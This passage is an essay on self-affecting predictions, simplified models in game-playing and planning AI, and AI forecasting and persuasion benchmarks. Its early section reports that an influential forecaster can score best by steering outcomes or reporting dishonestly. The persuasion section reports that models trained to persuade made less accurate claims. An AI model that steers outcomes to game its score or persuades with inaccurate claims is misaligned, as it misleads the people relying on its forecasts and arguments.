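The gain can be much larger. Perdomo imagines an event that is one percentage point more likely than the forecast when the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point less likely when the forecast is higher. Mixing forecasts of 50 per cent and slightly more is right on average, but the squared error is about 0.25, no better than guessing. If the forecaster announces that the event is certain, it happens 99 per cent of the time and the squared error is 0.01.

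Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A forecaster with enough influence can partly control the outcome instead of predicting it, and the usual ways of rewarding accuracy may encourage him to do so. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, such as squared error, a forecaster without influence gets the best expected score only by reporting what he believes. But *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a proof that for every such rule, there is some way the outcome could depend on the forecast that would make a dishonest forecast score best.

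### A bar that is too crowded

The economist Brian Arthur posed a harder puzzle in 1994, based on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that had Irish music on Thursdays. Each week, a hundred people decide independently whether to go, knowing only how many came in past weeks. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up and unpleasant if more do.

If everybody forecasts 40, all 100 people go, and if everybody forecasts 80, nobody does. Any shared forecast makes itself wrong because attendance drops from 100 to 0 when the forecast reaches 60. The drop is this abrupt because everybody has the same tolerance for crowds. If tolerances were spread evenly from 0 to 100 people, a shared forecast of 50 would bring the 50 most tolerant people and come true.

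Arthur kept everyone's tolerance for crowding the same but let their forecasts differ. In his simulation, each person had several simple rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and used whichever had recently been most accurate. Attendance varied from week to week but averaged about 60. When too many people used rules that forecast a quiet night, the bar filled up, those rules became less accurate, and some people switched. On average, about 40 per cent of the forecasts in use were above 60 and 60 per cent were below, but the particular rules in use kept changing.

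Average attendance was therefore predictable even though no rule for forecasting a particular week stayed reliable. A hundred people who each had a 60 per cent chance of going would also produce an average of 60, with typical swings of about five, so the stable average doesn't show that people reason as Arthur's simulated crowd did.

### Selling a regularity to investors

Share prices offer a better test with real people, because researchers publish ways of predicting them and the publication dates are known. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) examined 97 company characteristics that earlier studies had found to predict returns. For each one, they measured the profit from buying shares with high predicted returns and selling those with low predicted returns.

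Between the end of the data in the original study and the study's publication, a strategy's profits were on average 26 per cent lower than in the original data. After publication, they were 58 per cent lower than in the original data.

The fall to $74 is an upper estimate of the statistical luck in the original profit, since some investors may have learned of a finding before publication and traded on it. McLean and Pontiff attributed the further $32 fall to investors trading on the published research. When investors buy a share because research suggests it is underpriced, they raise its price and leave less profit for the next buyer. Profits fell more for strategies that had looked more profitable, and stayed higher in shares that were risky or hard to trade. This fits the explanation, since investors stop trading on a finding when the remaining profit no longer covers the cost and risk.

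Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller later studied 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Publication apparently weakens a pattern only when investors can trade on it cheaply and on a large scale. AI systems that trade on prediction markets will face the same competition for any pattern that others can find.

Trading can also make a regularity stronger. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published a way to calculate what an option should cost. Traders used the formula to find underpriced and overpriced options, and their trades pushed prices towards those the formula gave. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo's study of this case, in which the model "made itself true". The effect did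 not last. After the crash of October 1987, traders charged more for protection against another crash than the formula implied.

### Making society fit the model

When a society is too irregular for a government to administer, the government often simplifies the society itself so that a short description fits it. This is the main subject of Scott's *Seeing Like a State*.

The metric system is one success. Scott notes that a pint in eighteenth-century Paris was 0.93 litres, while in one French village it was 3.33. A tax official or merchant who read "100 pints" had to know where the figure came from. With the metric system, a number and a unit were enough. French people adopted it slowly, and Napoleon allowed a return to customary units in 1812, but the law required metric units from 1840. The regularity now largely maintains itself, because a merchant whose customers all use litres has good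 reason to use them too.

In his best-known example, Scott treats a failure in forestry as a parable for what planners do to societies. In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony wanted to forecast how much timber they could cut each year. They cleared mixed woodland and planted rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, all the same age. Tables of expected growth now described the forest well, and the first crop grew very well. Later crops did worse, and Scott cites a 20 to 30 per cent loss of production within two or three generations of trees. The first crop drew on soil that the old forest's mixture of plants, insects and fungi had built up.

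Measuring grain in litres doesn't make it grow any worse, but the foresters had removed some things that the spruce needed. Because a crop of spruce took around 80 years to mature, their model looked successful for most of a century.

### Which regularities survive

A regularity is likely to keep holding when people act on it if their reactions don't affect the outcome, or if they gain by keeping to the pattern. It is likely to fail if they gain by departing from the pattern, or if they can change the cue without changing the outcome.

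| Regularity | Effect of use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customers buy more rice before a holiday | Survives | The shopkeeper's order doesn't affect what her customers want to eat |
| Other drivers keep to the right | Grows stronger | Each driver is safer doing what the others do |
| Practice predicts exam marks | Mostly survives | Students who practise more to improve the forecast also learn more |
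| Books at home predict exam marks | Weakens | Families can buy books that nobody reads |
| High inflation goes with low unemployment | Breaks down | It requires people to be surprised by the inflation |
| A company's characteristics predict its share returns | Weakens until trading no longer pays | Each buyer raises the price for the next |
| The bar is quiet after a busy week | Disappears | Everyone who expects a quiet night helps to fill the bar |

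Whether a regularity lasts also depends on how many people act on it. A driver who finds a quick back street can use it for years if she keeps it to herself, but it will stop being quick if an app sends a thousand cars down it.

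## How AI systems plan and predict with simplified models

Researchers can use chess to study how much of a problem a player can safely leave out, because its written rules are complete. A winning chess move also keeps winning however many players learn it, unlike a quick back street, which can become slow as more drivers use it.

In 1973, Simon and the psychologist William Chase showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master placed about 16 of some 25 pieces correctly, and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner. Simon and Chase concluded that he recognised familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and estimated that a master knows tens of thousands of these patterns. If each group contains three or four pieces, he can remember the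 board as about seven items. The patterns also bring promising moves to mind, so he examines very few of the possible continuations. The experiment had only three players. Later studies confirmed the large difference on real positions but found that masters also keep a small advantage on random ones.

### Searching more or judging better

Early chess engines evaluated positions crudely and compensated by searching enormous numbers of them. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading engine of the older kind, while examining tens of thousands of positions a second, compared with Stockfish's tens of millions. AlphaZero had played against itself to train a neural network that estimates who is likely to win from a position and which moves are worth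 examining.

A program that checks every continuation can look only about two moves further ahead if it runs a thousand times faster. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so each further move multiplies the number of positions by 30, and two moves multiply it by 900. Engines gain more than this because they skip many poor continuations, but a slower program with better judgment can still compensate for examining fewer positions. Stockfish now has a neural network too.

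Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a program could play chess without working out the opponent's replies. They took 10 million online games and had the chess engine Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. They then trained networks to reproduce these 15.3 billion estimates. Their program plays the legal move with the highest estimate from the network.

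Their largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, and memory can't explain this, because fewer than 2 per cent of the puzzle positions were in the training data. In a tournament between programs, however, it finished well below the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training data. (These ratings are on a different scale from the one for games against people.)

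| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 2299 | – |
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, a twentieth of a second per move | – | 2711 |

Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 412 points below its opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(412/400)), or about 9 points in 100 games. Search added more than 400 points to the ratings of both AlphaZero and Leela.

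Some of the network's weaknesses come from details that its designers left out. Its input describes the current board but not the earlier moves, and a game is a draw if the same position occurs three times. Two identical boards can therefore have different values, but the network cannot tell them apart. The designers also grouped the chances of winning into 128 bands, so a win in three moves and a win in five can be rated equally. The program sometimes switched between winning plans and risked a draw. To fix this, the designers had it consult Stockfish in overwhelmingly won positions, so its play against people involved some search.

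The essay *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) treats the remaining gap as evidence that no compact function can evaluate a chess position without search, though it concedes that nobody can prove this. The table weakens the argument, because another network, Leela's, played better without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela team, describes networks designed specifically for chess. One of them recognised a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break, and found the only move that draws. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that Leela networks of similar size outperform theirs with less computation. At least part of the gap therefore came from the design and training of one network, and nobody knows how much more of the search better evaluation could replace.

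### Planning without redrawing the board

AlphaZero needed the rules of chess to work out what the board would look like after each move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed this requirement. Their program, MuZero, learns its own substitute for the rules. In a video game such as *Ms. Pac-Man*, it works as follows:

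1. A representation function turns the recent screens into a list of numbers, called the hidden state.
2. A dynamics function takes the hidden state and a possible action, such as "left", and produces the points expected from that action and a new hidden state.
3. A prediction function takes a hidden state and produces a policy, which rates the possible next actions, and a value, which is the score expected from then on.
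4. MuZero repeats steps 2 and 3 along many imagined sequences of actions, concentrating on the promising ones, and then picks a real action.

Suppose MuZero predicts that moving left will earn 10 points and lead to a hidden state with a value of 200, while moving right will earn 50 points and lead to one with a value of 100. With no discount for delay, left is worth 210 and right is worth 150, so MuZero favours left without predicting what the screen will show.

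Training adjusts the three functions together so that their predictions, up to five steps ahead, match the points that followed, the later scores and the moves that the search ranked highest. The hidden state doesn't need to contain enough information to redraw the screen, so it can leave out the colour of the walls if that never affects the score.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also beat the previous best program in 42 of 57 Atari games. In Go, MuZero planned as well as a program given the true rules, even with ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. In the Atari games, extra planning helped little beyond about 100 simulated sequences, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there.

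### When two models are interchangeable

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a model of this kind has to get right. They start with a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and a function *v* that gives every state a value. A planner improves its estimate of a state's value with a calculation called a Bellman update:

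new value of a state = expected value of (reward + γ × *v*(next state))

Here γ discounts later rewards, and the expectation covers the actions the policy might choose and the states that might follow. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if they produce the same update for every combination of policy and function. A planner that uses only those policies and functions can swap one model for the other without changing any decision.

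A value-equivalent model can be wrong about what will happen. Suppose a taxi driver at a station can take a $20 fare. Seventy per cent of passengers go to the eastern suburb and 30 per cent to the western one, and she expects to earn another $100 that day whichever suburb she ends up in. Ignoring the discount on future earnings, the fare is worth 20 + 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 100, or $120. A model in which every passenger goes east gives 20 + 100, also $120, so she can ignore the western suburb and still make the same decisions.

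Then roadworks make the western suburb a bad place to find passengers, so she can expect to earn only $60 more from there. The fare is now worth $108, but the simpler model still gives $120. If waiting for an airport passenger is worth $115, the simpler model leads her to take the fare when waiting would be better.

Grimm and colleagues proved that the set of equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and value functions, until only a perfect model is left. For example, a full model of a world with 100 states and four actions contains 39,600 independent probabilities. If the model must give correct updates for ten independent value functions under every policy, up to 36,000 of those numbers can vary freely, but 100 independent value functions would fix them all.

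The researchers also found that, on tasks such as catching a falling ball, small models trained to get the updates right led to better decisions than those trained to predict the next state, especially when the models had to be very small. A small model wastes capacity when it has to predict things that don't affect the decision. People seem to save effort in a similar way when they ignore irrelevant obstacles in a maze.

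### Merging poker hands

Schrittwieser and colleagues note that MuZero does not directly handle games such as poker, where players have hidden cards. A poker player can't judge a bet by her cards alone, because its value depends partly on what opponents infer from it. Pluribus, a program for six-player Texas hold'em that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented in 2019, dealt with this by merging similar situations.

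Some poker hands can be merged without losing anything that matters to play. A player can be dealt 1,326 different two-card hands, but the suits are interchangeable before any shared cards appear, so only 169 cases are distinct: 13 pairs, 78 combinations of different ranks in the same suit, and 78 in different suits. Later in the hand, the poker program Pluribus also merged cases that were similar but not equivalent, such as a nine-high straight and a ten-high straight. It considered only a few bet sizes instead of every possible amount.

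Pluribus then played this smaller game against copies of itself, gradually favouring actions that would have done better in earlier hands. This produced a rough strategy for the whole game. During a real hand, it searched for a better strategy from the current situation onward. It treated similar cards as identical only when looking ahead to later betting rounds, because small differences could matter immediately in the current round.

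The search usually had to stop before the end of the hand. From that point, Pluribus assumed each player could choose among four strategies: the rough strategy, or one of three variants that folded more, called more or raised more. This kept it from relying on a plan that worked against only one kind of opponent.

Over 10,000 hands against professionals, Pluribus won about five big blinds (the larger of two forced bets) per hundred hands, with a standard error of about half that. It had no model of any individual professional. In two-player poker, an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average against any opponent. This isn't guaranteed with six players, so the evidence that Pluribus plays well comes from its results.

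### Predicting orbits without gravity

A program can also drop details it will need later. In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues used the term shortcut learning for cases where a network learns a rule that does well on the usual tests but fails when conditions change. For instance, a network may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

Suppose a network has to detect pneumonia in X-rays from two hospitals with equal numbers of patients. A third of the patients at one hospital have pneumonia, and 1 per cent at the other. Given one sick patient and one healthy one, a network that has learned only to recognise each hospital's X-ray machine could pick out the sick one about 78 per cent of the time. If both patients came from the same hospital, it would do no better than chance. Testing it on more X-rays from the same two hospitals would not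 reveal the problem.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for a subtler failure of this kind in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses in the seventeenth century, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling apples. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999.

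They then trained it further on a sample of the gravitational forces acting on the planets, but it predicted the rest poorly. The formulas that best described its force predictions differed across five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. A simple method recovered Newton's law every time when given the true masses, positions and velocities, so the data were sufficient.

They found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always proposed legal moves. But when the researchers trained one of these networks to reconstruct the board, it often produced a board with some pieces wrong but exactly the right set of legal next moves. The network had apparently merged boards that allow the same next moves, even though such boards can lead to different games later. This grouping is coarser than one based on causal states, which merges two pasts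 only if their whole futures match.

Training on moves still helped with a new task, judging which colour had more pieces on the board. A transformer with this training was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one without it. Vafa and colleagues also gave the force problem to three large language models from 2025 and got mostly poor results. The test was small, they didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, and those models are now more than a year old.

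### Whether the physics was there all along

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the orbit network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an arbitrary code, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not work out gravity. Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates directly and added small errors to them during training, so that the networks learned to recover from their own mistakes.

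The result then depended on how many past positions each network received. Networks that received only the last two encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly in their internal numbers (R² of about 0.999). Networks that received 100 encoded the ellipse's shape almost perfectly and the force less well (R² of about 0.9).

Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving:

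next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

But this method magnifies errors. If each position has an independent error with a standard deviation of one kilometre, the first two terms produce an error of √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2 kilometres. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out many of the errors. The networks that fitted ellipses predicted orbits more accurately, so here too the better predictor was further from the true mechanism. Liu and colleagues suspect that a network using Newton's method would predict better in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this.

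Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that Vafa's test can destroy the knowledge it looks for, because the test trains the network further and so changes it. They left a trained network unchanged and fitted only a linear formula to its internal numbers. This recovered a force that falls with the square of the distance, with a correlation above 0.90 on systems outside the training range. After the kind of retraining that Vafa's team used, the correlation fell to about 0.05. The retrained network had discarded speed and distance, which change along an orbit, and relied on mass, which stays constant.

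Vafa and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by pointing out that a network can contain information without using it. The two tests therefore measure different things. Internò's result suggests that the orbit network contained at least an approximate version of gravity, while Vafa's shows that the network did not apply gravity when learning a related task. The second result matters to anyone who plans to retrain a network for new problems, even if the first is right.

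The evidence about large language models is also mixed. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites studies in which networks trained only on text represented geographical coordinates, and others in which they lost track of changing situations or failed at causal reasoning over several steps. The studies that found failures date from 2023 and 2024, so their results may not apply to current models. *The Mouth is Not the Brain* (2026) calls it "far from clear" whether language models have a coherent model of the world, but says the most advanced ones may have an implicit one.

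Language models can be useful for planning even if their picture of the world is patchy. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes WebDreamer, a program in which a language model writes out what each possible click on a web page would probably do before the program chooses one. It did much better than programs that only react to the page. *World Models* adds that errors build up over long sequences of predictions. If each predicted step is right 95 per cent of the time and errors are independent, a sequence of 20 steps is entirely right only 36 per cent of the time.

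### What games leave out

Most of these successes come from games with fixed rules, a clear score and almost unlimited practice. The main version of MuZero trained on 20 billion frames of each Atari game, or more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second. By contrast, the US Federal Reserve makes about eight scheduled interest rate decisions a year and cannot replay any of them.

The score also determines what MuZero can ignore. A town has no single score, because its residents want different things. A council that wants only to speed up traffic can leave playgrounds out of its model, but it has to include them once it also cares about children. Grimm's theorem shows that, for planners in general, each additional independent value function reduces what a model can safely get wrong.

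Two hands that the poker program Pluribus treats as similar will still be similar next year, because players can't change the deck. A bank that groups borrowers by income and past repayments can't count on the same stability. After a factory closes or a new kind of loan appears, two borrowers in the same group may behave very differently, and the bank's old records may contain nothing that would have distinguished them.

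## AI against people at forecasting and persuasion

Forecasting world events tests an AI system on much of what games leave out. Until 2025, skilled people were clearly more accurate than AI systems in live tests, but the gap nearly disappeared in 2026.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which forecasters estimate the probabilities of events that haven't happened yet, so no AI system can have read the answers during training. A program generates half of the questions from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and are often about one-off political events. The institute compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

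In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best entry, Cassi's, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41 per cent of the time. This does not prove that they are equally accurate. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions.

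ForecastBench starts from the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. ForecastBench then converts the average into an index, 100 × (1 − √average). Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains that someone who always answers 50 per cent gets 50 on this scale, and perfect foresight gets 100.

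People and AI systems answered different questions, so the institute also adjusts for difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the market's squared error, so a forecaster scores well only by being more accurate than the market. The adjustment is necessary because the human forecasts are old. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), 39 superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved.

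Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares constantly improving machines with people tested at a single point in time. Good Judgment has a financial interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions. But the institute concedes that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

Dominus, a pseudonymous writer, points out that both the people and the AI systems saw the market's price for each market question. A forecaster who simply submitted that price would have scored 70.9 on the index in August 2026, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 when they were given the price and 51.5 when they weren't, hardly better than answering 50 per cent every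 time. Like Hayek's can-makers, they relied mostly on a number that other people had produced. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters showed much sign of improving on it.

### The Metaculus Cup and a controlled comparison

Metaculus holds a forecasting tournament called the Metaculus Cup three times a year. In the Cup that ended on 5 September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, the Hindustan Times reported. No AI system had won the Cup before. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winning bot and estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

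Metaculus bases the Cup's prizes on scores averaged over time, so entrants gain by being right early and staying right. Under its peer score, for example, if an event happens, a forecaster gets 100 times the natural logarithm of her probability, minus the average of the same quantity for everyone else. If she said 80 per cent throughout and all the others said 50, she gets 100 × ln(0.8/0.5), or 47 points. If she entered that forecast only halfway through the time the question was open, she gets about half as many. A bot can check the news on every open question at all hours, so some of its lead may come from checking more often rather than from better judgment.

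The Cup is weak evidence for other reasons too. The people who enter aren't necessarily the best forecasters. With about four new questions a week for four months, there are only around 70 questions, so luck can greatly affect the rankings. If the twenty strongest contenders were equally skilled and ten were bots, bots would take at least three of the top five places half the time.

Metaculus also runs a controlled comparison, which Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes. Ten of its Pro Forecasters, whom it chooses for their records on the site, answer a random sample of the questions in a tournament for bots. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so a bot can't get into the team through lucky answers to the questions that count. It then combines each team's forecasts and calculates, for an event that happens,

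head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

A negative average means the Pros did better. The last column below shows what the average score would mean for a single event that happened after the Pros had given it an 80 per cent chance.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Equivalent bot forecast |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
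| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% |

The Pros won every season, but neither of the 2026 results is statistically significant. In spring, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the Pros and the bots ran from −4.87 to 2.37 on 99 shared questions. The Pros did better on 64 per cent of those questions, but Metaculus notes that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even smaller difference in summer, with a p-value of 0.935. The best individual forecasters are still human, but only four of the ten Pros beat every bot in summer, compared with nine of ten in spring.

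The bots caught up faster than expected. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027. However, it based this projection on models answering a standard prompt, and the best bots use much more elaborate methods. In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. A near-draw is consistent with their prediction.

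### How a forecasting agent works

Most of the leading bots are agents, programs that call language models many times and give them tools such as web search. Cassi's system breaks a question into sub-questions, writes search queries, discards irrelevant or outdated documents, and has several models make forecasts. Another model then takes their reasoning as input and produces the final forecast.

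Suppose the question is whether a country's coalition government will fall within four months. An agent might proceed like this:

1. It looks for a base rate, the frequency of such events in the past. If similar coalitions fell ten times in 40 years of government, the chance for a period of four months is about 8 per cent.
2. It searches the news and finds that the finance minister has resigned over the budget.
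3. It splits the question. If there is a 70 per cent chance that parliament votes on the budget in time, and a 30 per cent chance that a vote would bring the government down, this route has a probability of 21 per cent. Adding the ordinary 8 per cent risk from everything else, on the assumption that the two are independent, gives 1 − 0.79 × 0.92, or 27 per cent.
4. It repeats the work with several models, which answer 22, 25, 27, 30 and 45 per cent, and takes the median, 27.
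5. It corrects for a habitual error. If its past forecasts have been too close to 50 per cent, it moves the new one outwards.

The last step often uses Platt scaling. The program converts the probability *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), multiplies them by a number it has estimated from past questions, sometimes adds a constant, and converts back. With a multiplier of 1.2 and no constant, 27 per cent becomes 23 per cent.

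These steps seem to help. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, reports that in the autumn 2025 tournament the five best agents beat a plain version of their model by 5 to 11 points per question, about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves. Prize-winners made a median of 28 model calls per question, compared with seven for other entrants. Among the winners, bots that explicitly worked out base rates tended to score higher. Both findings are correlations from a survey of bot makers, and better makers may do more of everything.

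Pooling forecasts from more bots helps only up to a point. In summer 2026, the combined forecasts of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, while those of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Averaging can't cancel errors that many weak bots share.

Developers can also give agents some of the repetition in forecasting that games provide. They show an agent only the documents available before a past event, ask for a forecast, change the instructions and try again. People cannot practise this way on events whose outcomes they already know. But an agent may also know the outcome, because the underlying model may have read about the event in training, and search engines sometimes return articles with the wrong dates. The Metaculus synthesis cites this problem as a reason to doubt several earlier claims of superhuman forecasting.

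In "Tetlock Among the Machines", a post in his newsletter Telling the Future (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville argues that people often use judgment because a proper analysis would take too long, which is an example of bounded rationality. He explains the bots' progress by their ability to do much more of the analysis and so take fewer shortcuts. For questions in the Metaculus Cup, an agent built by the start-up Preseen read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel. De Neufville works with Preseen and so has an interest in praising its agents, but he also calls recent tournaments "exhibition results" and lists mistakes that the agents still make, such as overconfidence and errors in applying probability.

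If he is right, the agents' gains come mainly from looking at more cues, and checking each one more thoroughly, than a person has time for. They still leave out nearly everything. The agent in the coalition example reduces a country's politics to a base rate, a vote and a resignation.

### Ranking thirty ventures

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested a task closer to business. They asked language models and people which of 30 American technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. All forecasts were finished by 2 November 2025, while the projects were still raising money. Forecasters saw a summary of about 500 words for each project, without its name or the amount raised so far.

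Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons (30 × 29). Counting each project's wins produced a ranking. The researchers also pooled three comparisons from each of 346 managers into a single ranking. Three investors, all current or recent MBA students with earlier experience in fields such as investment banking and consulting, ranked all 30 projects on camera and without technology.

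The researchers then compared each ranking with the actual one. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are the same.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Several versions of GPT-5 scored between 0.67 and 0.71. Combining forecasters, whether models or people, did not improve on the best model.

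Gemini's lead over the managers is clear (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor is less clear (p = 0.063). Gemini was also the best of 19 models, so some of its margin is probably luck. Three recent business students also don't represent professional venture capitalists. But all these models are at least a year old, and the result doesn't depend on Gemini alone.

Csaszar and colleagues present the result as evidence that models can ease the limits of bounded rationality, which they call "unbounding rationality". They cite Simon's account of human limits and give three reasons why a model might escape them. It can weigh many weak clues at once, it has been trained on descriptions of far more products than any person has read about, and it judges consistently where a person tires or changes her mind. The tournament illustrates the first and last reasons rather well, since a model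 could write an analysis for each of 870 comparisons, which no investor would have the patience to do.

The experiment doesn't show which of these advantages mattered, however. Capacity alone doesn't seem to explain the results, because larger models didn't consistently do better. GPT-5 Mini put 78 per cent of pairs in the right order, almost as many as Gemini, and the smallest Gemma model beat the largest, although thirty projects are too few to separate models with similar scores. The models and the people started from the same 500-word descriptions, so the models' advantage came from what they already knew or how they used the description.

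What they predicted was the combined behaviour of many backers, rather than which people would pay for a project.

### Conditions, causes and distant years

Most of this evidence concerns whether something will happen within a few weeks or months. Decision-makers often want to know what will happen if they do one thing rather than another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. In late 2026, experts at the institute still thought AI systems were behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions, but they had no new measurements.

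Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a town has an even chance of a recession. The council has an 80 per cent chance of closing the library in a recession and a 20 per cent chance otherwise. A local shop has a 30 per cent chance of failing in a recession and a 10 per cent chance otherwise, whether or not the library closes. The correct forecast gives the shop a 26 per cent chance of failing if the library closes and a 14 per cent chance if it stays open. A councillor would be wrong to read that gap as the effect of closing the library.

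Researchers can rarely check a causal forecast, because they see only what followed the actual decision. The institute is trying to overcome this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure that decision's effect. A system that forecasts the effects of decisions accurately in Freeciv might not do so in a real economy.

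Long-range forecasts are hard to test because nobody can score a ten-year forecast made in 2026 until 2036, and the Metaculus Cup lasts only four months. Forecasters also do badly where the past is a poor guide. According to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly usually works well, but may be the wrong method for a field that keeps departing from past trends.

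Forecasting companies point to their trading profits as further evidence. FutureSearch, whose bot came fifth in the Cup, had made 6 per cent since June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, a prediction market. Theo Summer, a founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

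No independent auditor appears to have checked what part AI played in these profits. Large winnings are also a poor test of skill, because the public hears mainly about the winners. Turning $35 into $1.9 million takes just under 16 doublings. Someone who bets everything on a fair coin 16 times has one chance in 65,536 of winning every time, so if a million people tried, about 15 would succeed. Summer may well have been skilful, but establishing that would require a record of all his bets and of what other people with similar tools won and lost.

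### Persuasion

A persuader also needs some model of other people, since she has to choose words that will change what they think or do. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Donations are a better test of persuasion than survey answers because agreeing costs the donor money.

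These are average effects on groups of people, so they don't show which individuals would give.

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), suggests how AI systems persuade. Hackenburg and another group of colleagues had about 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point to the average change in opinion. Models persuaded more when trained to persuade or instructed to pack the conversation with facts and evidence. These two methods also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

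The models in that study relied on one regularity, that people move towards a position when they hear many relevant claims for it, and did not need a detailed picture of each listener. They could also produce such claims faster than a person can. The regularity may be weaker outside an experiment. The participants had agreed to a conversation, whereas a voter can close the chat window, and a voter who hears equally many relevant claims from both sides may end up with her original view.

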